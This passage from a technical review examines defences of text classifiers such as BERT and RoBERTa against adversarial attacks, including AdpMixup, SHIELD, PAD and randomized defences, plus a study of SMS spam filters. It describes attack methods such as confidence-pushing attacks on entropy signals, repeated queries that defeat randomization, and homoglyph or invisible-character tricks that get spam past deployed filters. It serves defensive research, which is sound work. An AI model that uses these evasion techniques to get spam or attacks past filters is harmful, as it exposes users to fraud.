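with min and max now taken from the attack model's entropies. A confident attack model then has a low coefficient, which leaves most of the weight for its own adapter. If its range is 0.05 to 0.45 and its entropy on the new text is 0.17, a_attack is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. The final β is (0.25 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.275, so the mix is 27.5% clean adapter and 72.5% attack adapter. Using the formula from step 2 for both models would give a_attack = 0.70 and β = 0.475, and a confident attack model would lose weight instead of gaining it. Anyone rebuilding the system should check this step in the released code.

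The calibration is also fragile. Models tend to be especially confident on texts they trained on, so 100 training texts may give a narrow range of entropies. The formula also doesn't keep the coefficient between 0 and 1. If the highest recorded entropy were 0.30, the text in the example would have a_clean = −0.8.

When m attacks are known, AdpMixup computes a separate β for each one and averages the resulting mixtures:

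θ = θ₀ + [(β₁ + … + βₘ)/m] · A_clean + [(1 − β₁)/m] · A₁ + … + [(1 − βₘ)/m] · Aₘ

If a second attack in the example has β₂ = 0.60, the clean adapter gets 43.75% of the weight, the adapter for the first attack gets 36.25%, and the adapter for the second gets 20%.

This formula limits how far AdpMixup can specialise. No attack adapter can have more than 1/m of the weight, however well it suits the input. Every β also includes the same coefficient a_clean. As long as the coefficients stay between 0 and 1, two values of β can therefore differ by at most 1/2, and the weights of two attack adapters by at most 1/(2m), or 1/6 with three known attacks. AdpMixup can move most of the weight from the clean adapter to the attack adapters, but unlike a router, it can't use one attack adapter and leave out the rest.

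### Results with one, two and three known attacks

Nguyen and Le tested BERT and RoBERTa on five tasks with two classes each. Besides QNLI, they used MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive) and IMDB (the same for whole reviews). The six attacks are all black-box. TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PSO replace words, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger mainly edit characters.

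The table gives the RoBERTa results in per cent, averaged over the five tasks. The known attacks and the test attack are all word attacks, and the test attack is always left out of training.

| Method | Clean text, 1 known | Clean text, 2 known | Clean text, 3 known | Attacked, 1 known | Attacked, 2 known | Attacked, 3 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text only | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
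| Trained on attacked text only | 55.7 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| One model trained on both | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Equal average of adapters | 90.6 | 87.3 | 76.4 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 | 89.6 | 91.6 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 69.1 |

With three known attacks, AdpMixup scores about five points higher than the single model trained on everything, on both clean and attacked text. Training on the additional attacks raised the single model's score on attacked text by 3.6 points and AdpMixup's by 3.4, but the single model lost 3.8 points on clean text. AdpMixup avoids this loss because it can still give most of the weight to the clean adapter when the input looks clean.

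Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Nguyen and Le's text gives AdpMixup's scores as 65.8%, 66.8% and 68.6%, but these are the scores of the model trained only on attacked text. The dip to 89.6% on clean text is probably a misprint, since the scores for the separate tasks average 91.6%. For three known attacks, AdpMixup's scores for the separate tasks under attack average 68.7%, slightly less than the 69.1% in the table and almost the same as the 68.6% from training only on attacked text. The same pair of adapters scores 95.3% on clean SST-2 sentences in one list and 96.4% in another, so differences of less than one percentage point mean little.

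Averaging the adapters equally performed worse as more were added, even under attack. With equal weights, the clean adapter's share falls from a half with two adapters to a quarter with four. AdpMixup produces the same four-adapter mixture when every β is 0.25, so its nine-point lead must come from varying the proportions. Fixed averages of whole image classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023), averaging reached a worst-case accuracy of 42.0% over three types of attack, compared with 47.2% for one network trained on all three.

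On BERT, AdpMixup's accuracy under attack rose from 60.3% to 63.5%, while its accuracy on clean text stayed at about 83%. Training on attacked text alone gave higher accuracy under attack, rising from 61.4% to 65.4%, but accuracy on clean text fell to 44.3%.

### Transfer between character edits and word substitutions

Word substitutions and character edits belong to different noise families, so transfer between them is a harder test than transfer within one family. The next table compares the accuracy of AdpMixup, with one known attack, and the clean-trained model on attacked text.

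| Model | Test attacks | Clean training only | Adapter for an attack from the other family | Adapter for another attack in the same family | Adapter for the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Word | 49.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa | Character | 59.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 76.6 |
| BERT | Word | 50.0 | 63.5 | 60.3 | 66.4 |
| BERT | Character | 50.6 | 63.1 | 70.3 | 71.0 |

On RoBERTa, adapters trained on character edits closed 57% of the gap between clean training and training on the matching word attack. Adapters trained on word attacks closed 35% of the corresponding gap for character edits. Transfer was stronger on BERT, at 82% and 61%. On BERT, adapters trained on character edits also protected against word attacks better than adapters trained on a different word attack did.

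TextBugger replaces some words as well as editing characters, which could explain part of this transfer but doesn't seem to be the main reason for it. RoBERTa adapters trained on DeepWordBug, which only edits characters, averaged 62.9% on word attacks, compared with 61.4% for those trained on TextBugger.

So much transfer is surprising because in Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments, training on two kinds of noise gave almost no protection against a third. Their noise altered nearly every word, whereas these attacks target the few words that most affect the answer. A model could learn from either family to rely less on single words. But it could also learn something easier from the attacked texts, as discussed below.

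Nguyen and Le suggest using the mixing coefficients to identify the type of an unknown attack. On 100 texts from each attack, adapters received more weight on average when they had been trained on the same type of attack as the test attack, either replacing words or editing characters. This could help an operator who has many messages from the same source, but it's less useful for a single message because the coefficients vary so much. With TextFooler as the known attack, they report β as 0.58 ± 0.39 on MRPC and 0.62 ± 0.36 on QNLI. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the values are more spread out than a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which has a standard deviation of 0.29. They don't report how often the coefficients identify the correct type, so we can't compare AdpMixup with the accuracy that a router would need.

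### Attacks made for a different model

Nguyen and Le almost certainly generated the attacked texts against the original model, not the mixed model. In the earlier version, they state that they generated one fixed set this way and reused it to test every defence. The published paper doesn't repeat this, but the clean-trained RoBERTa's PWWS scores on all five tasks are identical in both versions, and its TextFooler scores differ by at most 0.6 points.

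Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured how much easier such a test is. They attacked a BERT model on SST-2 with TextFooler, then trained BERT again on the same data with a different random seed. Without any defence, the second model classified 45.4% of the fixed attacked texts correctly. When they ran TextFooler against the second model itself, its accuracy was 3.5%. Two retrained RoBERTa models scored about 41% on the fixed texts and below 10% under new attacks. Nguyen and Le's undefended RoBERTa scored 42.4% on the same task and attack, about what we would expect from a fixed set.

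The 69.1% in the first table therefore measures how well AdpMixup handles texts designed to fool another model. An attacker who can query AdpMixup would probably fool it much more often, though how much more often is unknown. In Si and colleagues' experiments, training RoBERTa on TextFooler examples raised its accuracy on SST-2 under new TextFooler attacks only from 5.4% to 9.7%.

They got a better result, 16.8%, by also training on blends of examples. Their method, AMDA, needs only one model and mixes the internal vectors and labels of two training texts in the same proportion. Nguyen and Le compared it with AdpMixup in a small test whose baseline scores match those for MRPC. The two methods scored about the same on the known attack (68.3% for AMDA and 68.6% for AdpMixup). AdpMixup led by 64.2% to 62.5% on a held-out attack, but that is a difference of about seven of MRPC's 408 test pairs.

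### What training on attacked text can teach

Training only on attacked text matched AdpMixup's accuracy under attack, but accuracy on clean text was about 55%, little better than guessing. This is odd, because a model that can classify attacked film reviews should classify clean ones more easily.

After training only on text altered by PWWS, BERT classified 82.6% of attacked SST-2 sentences correctly but only 19.3% of clean ones. Guessing would give 50%, so its errors on clean sentences were systematic. A possible explanation for these errors is that a model trained mostly on successful attacks can learn to predict the original model's answer and reverse it. An attack succeeds when the original model assigns the altered text to the wrong class, and with only two classes, the correct label is then always the opposite of that model's answer. Reversing the answer therefore works on attacked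 text but fails on clean text.

RoBERTa seems to have learned a different shortcut on MRPC. Three models trained separately on text altered by TextFooler, BAE and PSO each scored 68.4% on clean pairs, exactly the share of test pairs that are paraphrases. These three and a fourth, trained on PWWS, all scored exactly 70.0% on pairs altered by DeepWordBug. The simplest explanation is that all four almost always answer "paraphrase".

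These shortcuts could also explain part of AdpMixup's success, because its attack adapters are trained on the same kind of text. On MRPC pairs altered by TextFooler, AdpMixup and the model trained only on attacked text both scored 68.6%. On held-out PSO attacks, AdpMixup scored 64.2% and the other model 63.2%. A mixture could do well by using the clean adapter's answer when its confidence is high, and otherwise reversing that answer or choosing the most common class. This rule would transfer easily between character edits and word substitutions, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the text.

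The scores don't prove that AdpMixup works this way. Testing each attack adapter alone on clean text would help settle the question. So would testing on a task with more than two classes, where reversing an answer doesn't identify the correct one. Si and colleagues used such a task, sorting news articles into four topics.

### Attacks on the entropy signal

AdpMixup relies on the clean model being unsure about attacked text, but this uncertainty depends partly on when the attack stops. Most text attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, which leaves the wrong class only slightly ahead. An attacker could instead continue until the model is confident in the wrong answer.

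With the calibration range from the earlier example, a_clean is close to 0 when the wrong class has just over half the probability, about 0.54 when it has 90%, and 0.99 when it has 99%. The attack adapter's entropy still determines half of β, but the clean adapter, which gives the wrong answer, gains weight as the attack becomes stronger.

In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of attack on programs that detect attacked text. They continued four attacks until the model gave the wrong class a probability of at least 90% on three tasks and 70% on a fourth. The altered texts kept their meaning about as well as those from ordinary attacks. Human raters on SST-2 scored them 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for the ordinary attacks. Two leading detectors had lower F1 scores on these texts than random guessing. The attacks also badly weakened a simple detector that uses only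 the model's highest class probability. With two classes, that probability determines the entropy, so this detector uses the same signal as AdpMixup.

Yin and colleagues' defence measures uncertainty by how much the model's predictions change across repeated runs, some with randomly chosen parts of the model switched off and others with random words masked. This held up much better, but the main setting uses 10 runs of the first kind and 100 of the second.

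An attacker can also push entropy upwards. In *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that save time by stopping at an early layer once their entropy is low enough. Changing at most 10% of the words, through character edits or word replacements, removed about 75% of the time saved. Their attack used the models' gradients, so it needed more access than the attacks in the AdpMixup study. Against AdpMixup, raising the entropy would shift weight towards the attack adapters and defeat a shortcut that Nguyen and Le propose for saving computation.

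### The cost of mixing for every input

AdpMixup runs the clean model, every attack model and then the mixed model, which makes m + 2 runs for m known attacks. A single model trained on everything needs one. Averaging weights normally avoids running several models, but AdpMixup runs them all to measure their entropies. Averaging the outputs of the clean and attack models would take one run fewer, but Nguyen and Le did not include that simpler ensemble in their comparison.

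Their shortcut runs only the clean model at first, and the others only if its coefficient falls below a threshold. In a test on 1,000 inputs, 15% of them attacked, the system with a threshold of 0.4 missed a quarter of the attacked texts, and total accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%. It needed the attack adapters for at most about 30% of the inputs. With three known attacks, that is about 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 runs per input, still more than twice as many as a single model needs.

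The adapters save work during training, since a new attack needs only one more small adapter. The developer still has to run the attack on a large part of the training set to generate the attacked texts.

An image study offers a way to mix models for each input with less computation. In *DaWin*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2024) set the mixing weights of two image models by comparing the models' entropies, then group similar weights so that many images can share one mixed model. To estimate the potential gain, they also chose the mix using the correct answers. Average accuracy on five altered versions of a photo collection was 51.0% with a fixed mix, 55.0% with the best mix for each version and 60.6% with a separate mix for each image. The last figure is too optimistic as a target, because using the correct answer makes it possible to favour whichever model happens to be right.

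### Work since 2024

Later work has developed parts of the method separately. *Small Data, Big Noise*, a 2026 paper on robust parameter-efficient fine-tuning, uses adversarial training with small sets of added weights. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) averages language models in randomly chosen proportions, but the models specialise in skills such as mathematics and programming rather than types of noise. Its results under the DeepWordBug attack were inconsistent. For a merged general and mathematical model, random proportions raised accuracy on attacked text from 75.3% to 79.7% on a test of grammatical acceptability but lowered it from 90.4% to 87.8% on SST-2.

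*MixAT* (2025) trains a single large language model on two kinds of attack, one that rewrites harmful requests persuasively and one that changes the model's internal vectors. Generating the attacks once, before training, made the model much less robust than generating new ones against it as it learned. AdpMixup's adapters also learn from attacks generated in advance, so generating new attacks during training might improve them, though each adapter would then take more compute to train.

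## Ensembles whose members do not specialise by noise type

AdpMixup uses a separate adapter for each known attack, so its gains could come from what the adapters learned about the attacks or simply from combining several models. Ensembles whose members do not specialise by noise type help to separate these explanations. They can resist altered text because their members make different mistakes, or because their unpredictable behaviour makes attacks hard to plan.

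The value of different mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose three classifiers each get a share e of altered texts wrong, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If three classifiers each have an error rate of e and make their errors independently, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same text is 2.8% when e is 10% and 35.2% when e is 40%. If all three fail on the same texts, voting does not reduce the error rate.

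Unpredictability only matters against an attacker who learns from the system's responses. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of attack: score-based attacks use the model's probabilities, decision-based attacks use only its final answer, and blind attacks use neither. An ordinary typo is blind in this sense because it doesn't depend on the model's responses.

### Voting on answers to reading questions

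In *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (2021), the published version of their reading study, Wu, Arendt and Volkova tested a vote among models that differ only in how much noise they trained on. The models answer each question by selecting a run of words from an accompanying passage. A program replaced 25% of the passage's characters with homoglyphs, replaced 25% of its words with words that have similar vectors, or paraphrased its sentences. For each noise type, Wu and colleagues trained three models, with none, half or all of the training passages altered. The vote keeps every word that appears in at least two of the three answers. The test used the same noise type as the training, so the experiment does not measure how well the vote handles held-out noise.

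The correct answer to one question, about what the West used to justify control over eastern territories, is "Orientalism". When the passage contained replaced words, the clean-trained model answered "Orientalism", the half-noise model "behaviourism identities" and the all-noise model "The discourse of Orientalism". The vote kept "Orientalism", the only word that appears in two answers, and so was correct although two of the three models were wrong. When the passage contained homoglyphs, the clean-trained model answered "here" and the other two answered "Orientalism", which won by an ordinary majority. If the correct answer had been "The discourse of Orientalism", the same rule would have spoiled the all-noise model's correct answer on the replaced-word passage by cutting it to one word.

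The table gives the number of errors BERT made on two collections of questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. On clean passages, the clean-trained model made 1,732 errors on SQuAD and 6,089 on TriviaQA.

| Questions | Noise | Trained on clean passages | Half altered | All altered | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Homoglyphs | 4,028 | 1,931 | 1,856 | 2,509 |
| SQuAD | Replaced words | 2,981 | 2,858 | 2,941 | 3,329 |
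| SQuAD | Paraphrase | 1,766 | 1,951 | 1,966 | 2,500 |
| TriviaQA | Homoglyphs | 7,608 | 5,908 | 5,880 | 3,935 |
| TriviaQA | Replaced words | 6,575 | 6,796 | 6,890 | 4,982 |
| TriviaQA | Paraphrase | 6,120 | 5,924 | 6,007 | 5,080 |

Homoglyphs hurt performance the most and were the only type of noise for which training clearly helped. On SQuAD, training removed about 95% of the errors added by homoglyphs but at most 10% of those added by word replacement. Some of the word-replacement errors may be impossible to remove, because human readers judged that replacing words had preserved the meaning of only 65% of a sample of passages.

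The success with homoglyphs may be partly an artefact, because the program that inserted them never altered the answer itself. With a quarter of the characters replaced, a five-letter word stays intact only 24% of the time (0.75⁵), so a run of intact words is a strong clue to where the answer is. A model trained on such passages could learn to look for these runs. This would explain why the noise-trained models made fewer errors on TriviaQA passages full of homoglyphs than the clean-trained model made on clean passages. On SQuAD, an older model that builds its word vectors from characters showed the same pattern by a wider margin, with 3,115 errors on homoglyph passages after noise training against 3,732 on clean passages after clean training.

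On TriviaQA, voting made 14% to 33% fewer errors than the best single member. On SQuAD, it made more errors than the best member in every row, and on replaced words and paraphrases it did worse than all three members. A majority vote on whole answers would rarely do that, so assembling answers word by word probably damaged some that were already correct. By the formula above, a vote removes a smaller share of errors when its members are wrong more often, so the higher error rate that Wu and colleagues note on TriviaQA doesn't explain why voting did better there. Trimming could have helped on TriviaQA, since they also found that longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

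The TriviaQA paraphrase row suggests that much of the gain does not come from noise training. Training on paraphrases hardly changed the number of errors, yet the vote made 14% fewer errors than the best member, and fewer than a single model made on clean passages. A vote among three clean-trained models might have done nearly as well. Wu and colleagues did not include this control, so it is unknown how much voting alone contributed.

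Weighting the members by confidence, as AdpMixup does, would create a different problem, because a member can be confident when it is wrong. BERT trained only on SQuAD passages with homoglyphs had confidence above 0.8 even on questions it got wrong.

Wu and colleagues also made paraphrases that, unlike these alterations, targeted the model. The paraphrases had to avoid the five words in the passage that mattered most to the model's answer. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, they lowered BERT's F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 89.96 to 84.55. Wu and colleagues did not test the vote against this attack.

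### SHIELD's random mixture of heads

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, designed a defence specifically against attackers who search. Each edit in a search depends on the model's response to the last one, so the search works well only if the model stays the same from one query to the next. SHIELD replaces the last layer of a trained classifier with one that varies:

1. The rest of the classifier, which stays fixed, turns the text into a list of features.
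2. K small networks, called heads, each compute a list of class scores y from these features. Le and colleagues use five.
3. Another layer reads the features and the heads' scores and gives each head a weight w, which depends on the text.
4. The system draws a random number g for each head and computes the heads' shares, α = softmax((w + g)/τ).
5. The final scores are (1/K) · (α₁w₁y₁ + … + α_K w_K y_K).

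The temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. If three heads have weights 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the first head gets a 99% share without random numbers. Adding the random numbers −0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 gives sums of 1.7, 2.4 and 0.7, so the second head gets more than 99%. An attacker who sees the score change can't tell whether the edit or the change of head caused it.

Le and colleagues argue that a small enough τ preserves the ranking of the heads, so the randomness doesn't affect ordinary predictions. Their formula doesn't support this, because dividing by τ never changes the order of the sums w + g. With the weights in the example and the noise distribution they use, the first head ranks first only about 55% of the time, whatever the value of τ. Ordinary predictions are stable only if one weight is much larger than the others or the heads mostly agree.

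Switching between heads would not confuse anyone if the heads always agreed, so SHIELD also uses a penalty that favours heads that rely on different words. The penalty compares how each head's loss would respond to small changes in the word vectors, and is high when two heads respond alike. During training, it only influences whether each head has one, two or three hidden layers. The heads' internal weights are trained for accuracy alone, so the pressure towards diversity is fairly indirect.

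Le and colleagues tested SHIELD on four types of classifier, three tasks (film reviews, hate speech and clickbait) and 14 attacks. Accuracy under attack fell in 14 of the 168 combinations. Averaged over the attacks, accuracy rose by 15% to 70% in relative terms. The smallest gain was for a convolutional network on clickbait, from 65% to 75%, and the largest was for RoBERTa on film reviews, from 27% to 46%. Scores on clean text did not fall on average, and BERT needed only 8.3% more parameters.

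Over the three tasks and three of the strongest attacks, a plain ensemble of five recurrent networks averaged 24% accuracy, compared with 27% for a single undefended network and 54% for SHIELD. Training the five networks to respond to different features raised the ensemble's accuracy to 36%. A fixed average of five models is itself a fixed model, so the attacker can search against it in the usual way. Le and colleagues did not have enough memory to train plain ensembles of BERT or RoBERTa.

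SHIELD also beat adversarial training, by 58% to 45% on BERT and 62% to 44% on RoBERTa. But the adversarial training in this comparison alters word vectors, so the result doesn't show how SHIELD compares with a model trained on attacked text. Undefended RoBERTa averages 21% in this comparison, but its scores on the same nine tests in the main results average 34%. SHIELD's advantage over undefended RoBERTa could therefore be 28 or 41 points.

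Random weights and the search for diverse heads both contributed to the gain. Random weights alone raised RoBERTa's average from 21% to 36%, diverse heads alone raised it to 43%, and the full system reached 62%. For the convolutional network, the corresponding figures were 24%, 34%, 35% and 46%.

SHIELD doesn't train on attacked text, but its temperature, τ, was tuned using known attacks. Le and colleagues chose τ for each task by testing four values against TextFooler and DeepWordBug, two of the 14 attacks in the evaluation. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) later found that SHIELD was very sensitive to τ, with a strong trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A developer who sets τ without knowing the attacks may therefore get worse results.

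### PAD's three versions of one model

All of SHIELD's heads read the same fixed features, so an edit that corrupts the features can mislead every head. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, make the models differ at an earlier stage. They add a small plug-in to the first attention layer, the part of a transformer that first decides which words to connect with which. The plug-in learns three sets of changes Δ to the model's weights θ:

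θₘ = θ + Δₘ, for m = 1, 2, 3

This produces three models that share nearly all their weights, and their predictions are combined by voting. The plug-in needs about 1% as many parameters as three separate models.

Training rewards the three models for attending to different words. For each word, it scales each model's list of attention scores to length 1 and computes the squared volume of the shape that the three lists span. With two models, this would be sin²φ, where φ is the angle between their lists. It would be 0 if they attended to the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they attended to entirely different words. If one model relies on "like" in "I like this movie, it is really nice!" and the other two rely on "nice", an attacker who replaces "like" fools only the first model.

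PAD trains only on clean text, so comparing it with adversarial training suggests how much diversity can improve accuracy under attack without examples of noise. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews under attack. VIPER replaces characters with look-alikes, BertAttack replaces words with BERT's own suggestions, and SCPN paraphrases sentences.

| Method | VIPER | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BertAttack | SCPN |
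|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training only | 52.5 | 61.8 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 53.1 |
| Character attacks added | 53.5 | 68.0 | 41.5 | 30.5 | 49.5 |
| Word attacks added | 51.0 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Sentence attacks added | 52.0 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 56.0 |
| All three added | 53.0 | 67.0 | 42.5 | 33.5 | 54.0 |
| PAD | 55.5 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 57.5 |

The model trained on all three kinds of attack scored within two points of the matching specialist in every case, so mixing the attacks did little harm. PAD beat all these models, by 15 to 40 points on DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BertAttack but by only about two points on VIPER and SCPN. Using five models instead of three added about two points on average.

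### Searched attacks and fixed noise

PAD gained little against VIPER and SCPN, neither of which searches step by step. VIPER replaces each character with a fixed probability, as *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) explains, so it is closer to random noise than to a search. SCPN uses sentence templates, and Le and colleagues list it as the only one of their 14 attacks that doesn't search step by step. The next table shows the change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with no defence. It averages Yang and colleagues' results over three tasks and two models, BERT and RoBERTa.

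| Attack | Step-by-step search | Training on word attacks | SHIELD | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | No | −1 | +2 | +4 |
| SCPN | No | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| DeepWordBug | Yes | +3 | +11 | +22 |
| BertAttack | Yes | +9 | +17 | +34 |
| TextFooler | Yes | +13 | +25 | +36 |

SHIELD gained 11 to 25 points against the attacks that search and almost nothing against the others. Le and colleagues' own results are similar but less regular. In those results, SHIELD gained an average of about 4 points against SCPN, with individual results ranging from a loss of 5 to a gain of 21, and an average of about 15 points against the other 13 attacks.

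We would expect this pattern if SHIELD worked mainly by misleading the search, but the attacks also make different edits, so the pattern isn't proof. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains to VIPER's unfamiliar characters and SCPN's heavy restructuring of sentences. PAD shows the same pattern although its three models are fixed once trained, so random signals can't be the only explanation. A vote may also hide information from an attacker, since the count can stay at three to nil while the models become less certain. Whether this happened depends on what scores the attacks received, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

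A cleaner test would compare the same attack with and without a live search. Neither study did this for SHIELD, but *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) did it for a defence that rewrites each text before BERT reads it. One version of the defence replaces a quarter of the words with random synonyms, and another translates the text into a second language and back. The researchers applied each version first to the texts produced by finished attacks on the undefended model, then to every query during a new attack. The table gives accuracy on sentences from film reviews.

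| Attack | Rewriting | No defence | Finished attacks | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Random synonyms | 36.2 | 59.6 | 74.5 |
| TextFooler | Translation and back | 36.2 | 76.6 | 36.0 |
| BertAttack | Random synonyms | 11.8 | 35.2 | 68.5 |
| BertAttack | Translation and back | 11.8 | 54.1 | 8.5 |

Random synonyms raised accuracy by about 23 points on finished attacks, where the attacker was no longer searching for edits. During a live search, they added a further 15 points against TextFooler and 33 against BertAttack, probably by confusing the attacker. Translation repaired finished attacks better but did not help against a live search, presumably because it gives the same result each time, so the attacker can search for edits that survive it.

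The gain on finished attacks doesn't imply a similar gain on typos. Most attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, so almost any disturbance can change it back, as retraining did in Si and colleagues' test. Typos that mislead a model may not leave it so close to the right answer. SHIELD's heads could still help with typos if they happened to make different mistakes on them, but the VIPER results give little reason to expect much benefit.

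Randomness can protect a single model just as well. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvFooler, which adds small random numbers to the vectors inside a trained classifier each time it processes a text. It uses no ensemble and no extra training. On long film reviews, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.4% to 63.7%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 93.2% to 92.7%. A large gain against search-based attacks is therefore weak evidence that combining models has made them better at handling altered text.

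An attacker can partly undo this protection by repeating queries. Hoang and colleagues show that small random changes inside the model scatter individual measurements of a word's importance but leave their average about the same. If two words have true importances of 0.30 and 0.20, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, an attacker who measures each word once ranks them wrongly 36% of the time. Averaging 25 measurements of each word reduces this to about 4%. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such an attacker.

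Wang and colleagues tested a mild version of this averaging, with five random rewritings per step, against a system that applies random synonyms only to texts it flags as suspicious. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 7 points, depending on the task and attack. Five repetitions reduce the random error only by a factor of about 2.2, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do with more repetitions. TextFooler needed an average of 456 queries per review against Hoang and colleagues' undefended RoBERTa. Repeating each query 25 times would take about 11,400 queries per review, which a service could prevent by limiting queries.

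## SMS spam filters tested on attacks left out of training

Salman and colleagues tested noise training and voting on the same altered spam messages, with most of the attacks left out of training, a direct comparison that few studies make on held-out noise. They conclude that noise training protects a filter well only against noise from the same family it was trained on, and that a vote among different models protects against some of the rest. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks, and the vote blocks many more legitimate messages than a single good model does.

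### Nine ways to disguise a message

The study uses about 67,000 text messages from 2012 to 2024, 39% of them spam. Salman and colleagues set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing, then altered a few hundred of the spam messages using nine attacks. The table shows each attack applied to the word "prize".

| Attack | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | pri ze | A space splits the word |
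| Deletion | prze | A letter other than the first disappears |
| Swap | przie | Two neighbouring inner letters change places |
| Insertion | prizxe | A random letter appears |
| Similar character | pr1ze | A digit or symbol replaces a letter |
| Similar word | award | A word with a similar vector replaces the original |
| Invisible character | prize | A zero-width space hides inside the word |
| Homoglyph | prіze | A Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin "i" |
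| Reordering | prize | The stored letters are "ezirp", and a control character makes the screen show them backwards |

The visible attacks change little of each message. Apart from whole-word replacement, they change at most one character per spam keyword, and the paper's formula allows only one altered keyword per message. The three attacks that use Unicode run on code released with an earlier study and don't follow these limits. Salman and colleagues don't report how many characters these attacks changed, so a message with homoglyphs may be much more heavily altered than one with a deleted letter.

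An attack on a phone's filter matters only if the altered characters reach the phone. The researchers tested this by sending ten messages for each Unicode attack from one Samsung phone to another and to an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones, but reordered text did not, because the sending app corrupted the reordering control character as the user wrote the message. The researchers therefore exclude reordering from the realistic threats. That may be too optimistic, since businesses send most commercial spam from computers, which don't use a phone's messaging app. The test also used only one SIM card in one country.

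### Filters already in use

They sent the altered messages to three spam-filtering apps from a newly registered number, so the apps had to classify each message by its content, without any sender history. Because every altered message is spam, the scores here and below are detection rates, the percentage of spam messages that a filter flags.

| App | Unaltered | Spacing | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
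|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android) | 89.6 | 47.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield (iPhone) | 78.5 | 51.4 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS (iPhone) | 79.3 | 54.8 | 46.3 | 40.4 |

So a spammer could get more than half of these messages past any of the apps with a change that the reader can't see. Detection rates for the remaining visible attacks were between 58% and 73%. The paper also lists rates of 32% to 37% for reordered text, which is odd because it states that such messages can't be delivered to the phones.

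The apps also misclassified ordinary messages. VeroSMS missed 24% of unaltered spam in the main test and flagged 13% of legitimate messages. Three online services designed for general text or email did worse. SpamHunter missed 85% of the spam and OOPSpam 69%, while Plino flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. Salman and colleagues also downloaded 33 spam models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but only 11 would run. The seven most accurate caught between 18% and 71% of spam with homoglyphs.

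### BERT trained on two of the nine attacks

The researchers then trained their own filters. The best was a small version of BERT, with about 29 million parameters, which caught 99.0% of the unaltered messages in the attack set. They trained a second version with added copies of a tenth of the training spam, altered using only two of the nine attacks (inserted letters and invisible characters). They held out the other seven. A third version, trained on all nine attacks, shows how much a filter can gain when none are held out.

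| Held-out attack | Family | No noise training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine | Gain from two attacks | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Same | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Deletion | Same | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 3.3 | 94% |
| Swap | Same | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 3.3 | 92% |
| Similar character | Same | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 3.1 | Over 100% |
| Similar word | Same | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 2.0 | Over 100% |
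| Reordering | Different | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 7.7 | 66% |
| Homoglyphs | Different | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 38.4 | 66% |

Without noise training, BERT caught 41.3% of the spam with homoglyphs. Training on the two other attacks raised this to 79.7%, and including homoglyphs in training raised it to 99.5%.

Salman and colleagues base their conclusion on the gap between training on two attacks and training on all nine. The gap is at most 2.3 points for the five attacks they put in the same family as letter insertion, 4.0 for reordering and 19.8 for homoglyphs. They call the robustness "class-bounded", meaning nearly complete within the family and much weaker outside it.

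The small gaps within the family are very weak evidence that the two-attack training transferred. BERT already caught 94% to 97% of these messages without any noise training, and training on all nine attacks added at most 4.6 points, so the gap could hardly have exceeded 4.6 points even with no transfer. Compared with no noise training, the two-attack training added about three points within the family and 38 points for homoglyphs, so it helped most on an attack outside the family's supposed boundary.

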